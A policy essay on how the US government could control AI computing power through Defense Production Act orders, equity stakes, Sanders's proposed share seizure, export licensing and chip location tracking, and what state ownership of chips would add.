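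The government could also order computing time, which cloud companies already sell. Repeating the training run for Grok 4 would take about 160,000 H100s for three months. One-year contracts cost $2.35 per chip per hour in the spring of 2026, so the run would cost roughly $820 million. Buying that many chips in used servers would cost about $3.4 billion.

Under a second, much broader power in Title I, the President can require a company to accept a contract and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. The government rationed copper and aluminum this way during the Korean War, and redirected vaccines and test kits during the COVID-19 pandemic. Otherwise presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, so courts have said little about its limits.

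Before using Title I to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense. He must also find that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs without significant dislocation and hardship in that market. In a chip shortage like the one in 2026, he could probably make both findings. An allocation order might then reserve a fifth of every large cloud company's capacity for defense work, and could arguably bar a particular developer from renting any capacity.

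Unlike title, these powers are temporary. In September the U.S. Congress moved the Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. A pending bill would add five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, over its model Claude rather than chips. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms.

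Rozenshtein argues that an order's legality would depend on what the government demanded. The government might want the same Claude without the contractual restrictions, or it might want Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing such work.

The Defense Production Act clearly lets the government redirect a product that a company already sells. Some agencies think it also lets the government demand a product the company doesn't make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, replies that Congress would have had to say so clearly. The Commerce Department's own regulation lets a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

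The government could argue that Claude has the same weights and capabilities with or without the contract's restrictions. Anthropic could argue that the restrictions are part of the service, and that it sells no unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favors the government.

Forced retraining would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. When the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order it, though that case involved an older and weaker statute. Anthropic could also argue that training decisions are expression that the First Amendment protects.

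When the deadline passed, the administration tried to hurt Anthropic's business instead. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that this label was hard to reconcile with the claim that national defense depended on Claude.

A demand for computing time would avoid most of these difficulties. Microsoft and Amazon rent out chips by the hour to almost anyone, so the government would be asking for a product they already sell. The difficulties would return if the government demanded that a cloud company rewrite its chips' firmware or build a special facility. A company might also comply without a formal order, since refusing a lawful one is a crime. Baker writes that "the availability of potential authority" can be enough leverage.

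### The Vanderbilt plan for a public cloud

In *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Dodge (2024) proposes that the government use the Act to buy its own GPUs from manufacturers, without taking anyone else's. Researchers and public agencies could then use a cloud that doesn't belong to one of a few large companies. Dodge expects this to increase competition and make the supply of computing more resilient.

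The plan would use Title III of the Act, which lets the President buy industrial resources or critical technology "for Government use or resale", and Title I, which would put those purchases ahead of other buyers' orders. To use Title III, he must declare that GPUs are essential to national defense, that supply would otherwise be inadequate, and that buying them this way is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical method. Congress must approve any action above $50 million. The President can waive these requirements in a national emergency, or if he determines that a shortage would severely impair national defense, and presidents often do.

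The legal argument for buying some GPUs is fairly strong, since the military uses them and Congress added computer systems to the Act's definition of critical infrastructure in 2003. It's weaker for a cloud that mainly serves academic researchers. Dodge also relies on the Act's renewable energy clause, arguing that AI could help choose sites for wind farms, which seems a stretch.

Money is the bigger constraint. The Act's fund can carry no more than $750 million, not counting the current year's appropriations. At $285,000 for a new server with eight H100s, $750 million buys about 21,000 chips, or 0.05 percent of the world's stock in the fall of 2026. Dodge cites an estimate that Microsoft needed 20,000 such servers, or 160,000 chips, to add ChatGPT to Bing. Congress could appropriate more, but it could also spend that money directly on a public cloud.

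Critics of the Act object to any use of it for industrial policy. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have subsidized favored industries under an ever wider definition of national defense. A recent example is Trump's October memo on oil, which calls refining essential to national defense and opens the way to federal money for pipelines and fuel storage, according to The Straits Times.

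### Shares in chip companies

By late 2026 the Trump administration had acquired stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest stake is in Intel. Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China, and days later announced that Tan had agreed to give the government about 10 percent of the company. The government paid with $8.9 billion it had already awarded to Intel: $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military.

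The Intel stake has been a good investment so far. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that its value reached $61 billion before a selloff reduced it to about $41 billion. But the stake gives the government almost no control. Under the terms Intel announced, the government has no board seat and votes with the board on most questions.

When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the U.S. government received a "golden share", which lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad, but gives it no share of the profits. A golden share in a hyperscaler could similarly let the government veto the sale of a data center or the lease of chips to a foreign customer. However, the government got its golden share in U.S. Steel because the merger needed federal approval, and the hyperscalers don't need approval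 for a merger.

Trump has also talked about buying part of Nvidia, though more tentatively than the headlines suggest. On 23 November he told CNBC that he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) quotes him telling the New York Post that he had thought about the idea without raising it, and that it was "probably not too late". A tenth of Nvidia would cost several hundred billion dollars at the market price and would not include any chips Nvidia has already sold.

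The proposals for AI developers are mainly about sharing profits. In early June, Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). In one version, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, though Anthropic stayed out of it. Trump argued that a government stake would make the American people rich (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026).

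Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, reported in July that OpenAI might donate 5 percent of the company. According to Mint, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the idea, along with the suggestion that other leading companies contribute similar stakes, so it is a reported proposal rather than a signed offer. The stake would give the public a claim on OpenAI's profits but hardly any hardware, because the company rents nearly all its chips.

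No general statute covers these deals, and Mint's analysts call the legal authority for many of them untested. Congress hasn't approved this portfolio, though it approved the 2008 bank rescues in advance. Williams (2026) reports in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* that a Senate defense panel wanted limits on the Pentagon's direct investments, an oversight board and regular briefings.

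### Sanders's plan to take half

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in the New York Times that the federal government take 50 percent of the stock of the major AI producers. He called it a one-time tax. He argued that the companies had trained their models on the work of writers, scientists, artists and ordinary citizens, mostly without permission or payment, so the wealth those models generate should benefit everyone. He also wanted the public, not a few billionaires, to control the technology.

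This plan is far closer to nationalization than the Intel deal, because the government would take half of each company's shares without paying for them. It still wouldn't take title to any chips. If the plan covered Google and Meta, the government would have a large say over millions of chips that those companies would still own. Canada gained control of Eldorado's uranium in much the same way, by taking the company's shares, though it paid for them.

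The legal objection is that the plan takes property without compensation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, a post on a blog run mostly by law professors, treats stock as private property, so seizing half of it is a taking even if the owner keeps the rest. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, the Supreme Court found a taking where a landlord only had to allow a cable company's equipment on a roof. The post argues that calling the measure a tax doesn't avoid the problem, because the government could then seize a house and call it a tax payable in land.

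That objection is probably right about the plan as Sanders described it. A tax on corporate profits, even a very high one, would be much safer in court. A tax on owning stock might fall under the separate rule that Congress must divide direct taxes among the states by population. Sanders could avoid both problems by having the government pay for the shares, but that would cost an enormous amount and defeat the plan's purpose, which was to recover wealth he thinks the companies took.

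The Volokh post concedes that Trump's method of getting stakes in companies through subsidies and regulatory pressure is less obviously unconstitutional. A president may therefore acquire more by bargaining with companies one at a time than a senator could by asking Congress for a general law.

### Licenses and tracking

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens AI chips to fissile material but does not call for state ownership of them. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to know where every high-end chip is and to keep dangerous groups from getting any, through measures such as export licenses, resale records, inspections, and security features in the chips.

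An important similarity between AI chips and fissile material is that a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips, just as a handful of plants made enriched uranium. The comparison is weaker for detection, since chips emit no radiation. It also leaves out the 1946 rule giving the government ownership of fissile material. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a government crash program to build superintelligence, partly because they expect rival states to sabotage it. Their proposal is closer to the 1946 Act's licensing of privately owned uranium ore.

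One way to track a chip is to time its replies. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a cryptographic key stored in the hardware. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the answer comes back in 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be much more than 500 kilometers away. Several servers in different cities can narrow down the location. The check shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it's computing or who is using it.

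In December 2026, Congress was close to requiring something like this. The Chip Security Act would make exporters verify the location of advanced chips sold abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which covers chip exports to China, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines. Nvidia had begun asking some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips.

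A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied against the Gain AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese companies could. The act would have been a kind of priority order for private buyers, and it would have cost the government almost nothing.

The US government can already require licenses for chips installed abroad. The Commerce Department's November rule on foreign data centers can require a license when a site starts using its existing chips to supply significant computing power to a Chinese company, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

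Licenses can also raise money. A January 2026 rule required sellers of certain AI chips to China to direct part of their proceeds to the US government, an estimated 15 to 20 percent according to Mint.

In June the Commerce Department used export controls to shut off public access to two leading AI models within weeks, without buying or seizing anything. The restrictions forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from public use, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the Anthropic order, a legal technology firm sued, and the department rescinded the controls at the end of the month.

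The weakness of licensing is that it depends on the officials who issue the licenses. By May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, which the Pentagon now lists as a Chinese military company. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures from records that a House committee chairman released. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions. State ownership wouldn't solve this problem, since officials of the same government would decide who could use the chips.

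Domestic chips are mostly outside the licensing system, because nobody needs a license to buy an H100 in Texas. President Biden came closest to a domestic register in 2023, when he used the information-gathering title of the Defense Production Act to order companies to report large computing clusters and their locations. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed. Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Such reporting would be a very small burden on owners, and the government would need the same list for any later purchase.

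### The argument over public ownership

Sanders argues for public ownership of AI companies on grounds of fairness and democratic control. He says society should share the proceeds because it produced the knowledge these companies use, and that shareholders alone shouldn't control a technology this important. Trump and Altman propose a milder version in which citizens become investors, which Trump says would also make AI more popular.

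Others argue for government control on security grounds. In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that private laboratories can't protect their models from foreign intelligence services, and that superintelligence would matter too much militarily to leave to start-ups. He expects the government to take charge through arrangements similar to its partnerships with defense contractors, with private companies still doing much of the work.

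Opponents doubt that the government would use its power well. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a referee, and that a referee with a stake in one team has a reason to favor it. An administration that owned part of Intel might be slow to license a competitor's chips. Trump also holds tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, though the White House says outside institutions manage them.

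The Volokh post argues that nearly everything people make depends on earlier knowledge, so Sanders's reasoning would justify confiscating a car or a refrigerator. It says creators whose work the companies misused should sue for damages, because a federal stake would pay the government, not them. It also warns that public ownership would put a dangerous technology under a single political authority, a power progressives may not want Trump to hold.

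Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, has argued since his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should mostly deal with harms as they appear. By that standard, state title to the chips is the worst option, because nobody could use one without the state's consent.

The warning about concentrated power is a strong objection to a complete monopoly but a much weaker one to a public cloud with 21,000 GPUs. Most of the advocates' goals don't require title to chips. Taxes or shares can spread the wealth, and safety rules can restrict dangerous models. Aschenbrenner's security argument comes closest to requiring public ownership, because guarding a model from spies may require control of the building, the staff and the hardware. But the government already sets security rules for private defense contractors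 that keep title to their own equipment.

### What title alone would add

A government that owned every chip could exclude all other users without needing a reason. It could also move the chips, dismantle them, or keep them idle for years. A priority order only puts the government first, and other customers can use whatever is left. A license rule lets it forbid particular sales or uses, but the chips' owner may do anything the rule doesn't mention. Shares give it votes in a company that still has other shareholders and contracts.

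Regulation and ownership differ mainly when no rule covers a use. If a developer finds a dangerous new way to use 1,000 chips, a regulator has to notice and prohibit it, while a state that owned the chips could refuse when the developer asked to use them. This matters most to people who think the dangers of AI will be hard to foresee.

In 1946, Congress gave the Commission title to fissile material and also made it a crime to possess the material without the Commission's authorization. That ban alone would have kept private companies out. Congress could similarly prohibit training runs above a certain size without taking any chips. In 1946, title mostly added convenience, since it let the Commission lend out material on its own terms, recall it, and own whatever plutonium a licensee produced.

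Excluding other users also costs the government money, whether it rents the chips or buys them. If it used an allocation order to claim every hour of a cluster, a court might treat that as a temporary taking and award rent. At $2.35 an hour, a year's rent for an H100 is roughly what the chip is worth in a used server, but about a third of that rent covers running costs, which the government would also have to pay if it owned the chip. On those figures, renting is cheaper than buying if the government wants exclusive use for less than about 18 months. That threshold would be shorter if it could resell the chips afterwards.
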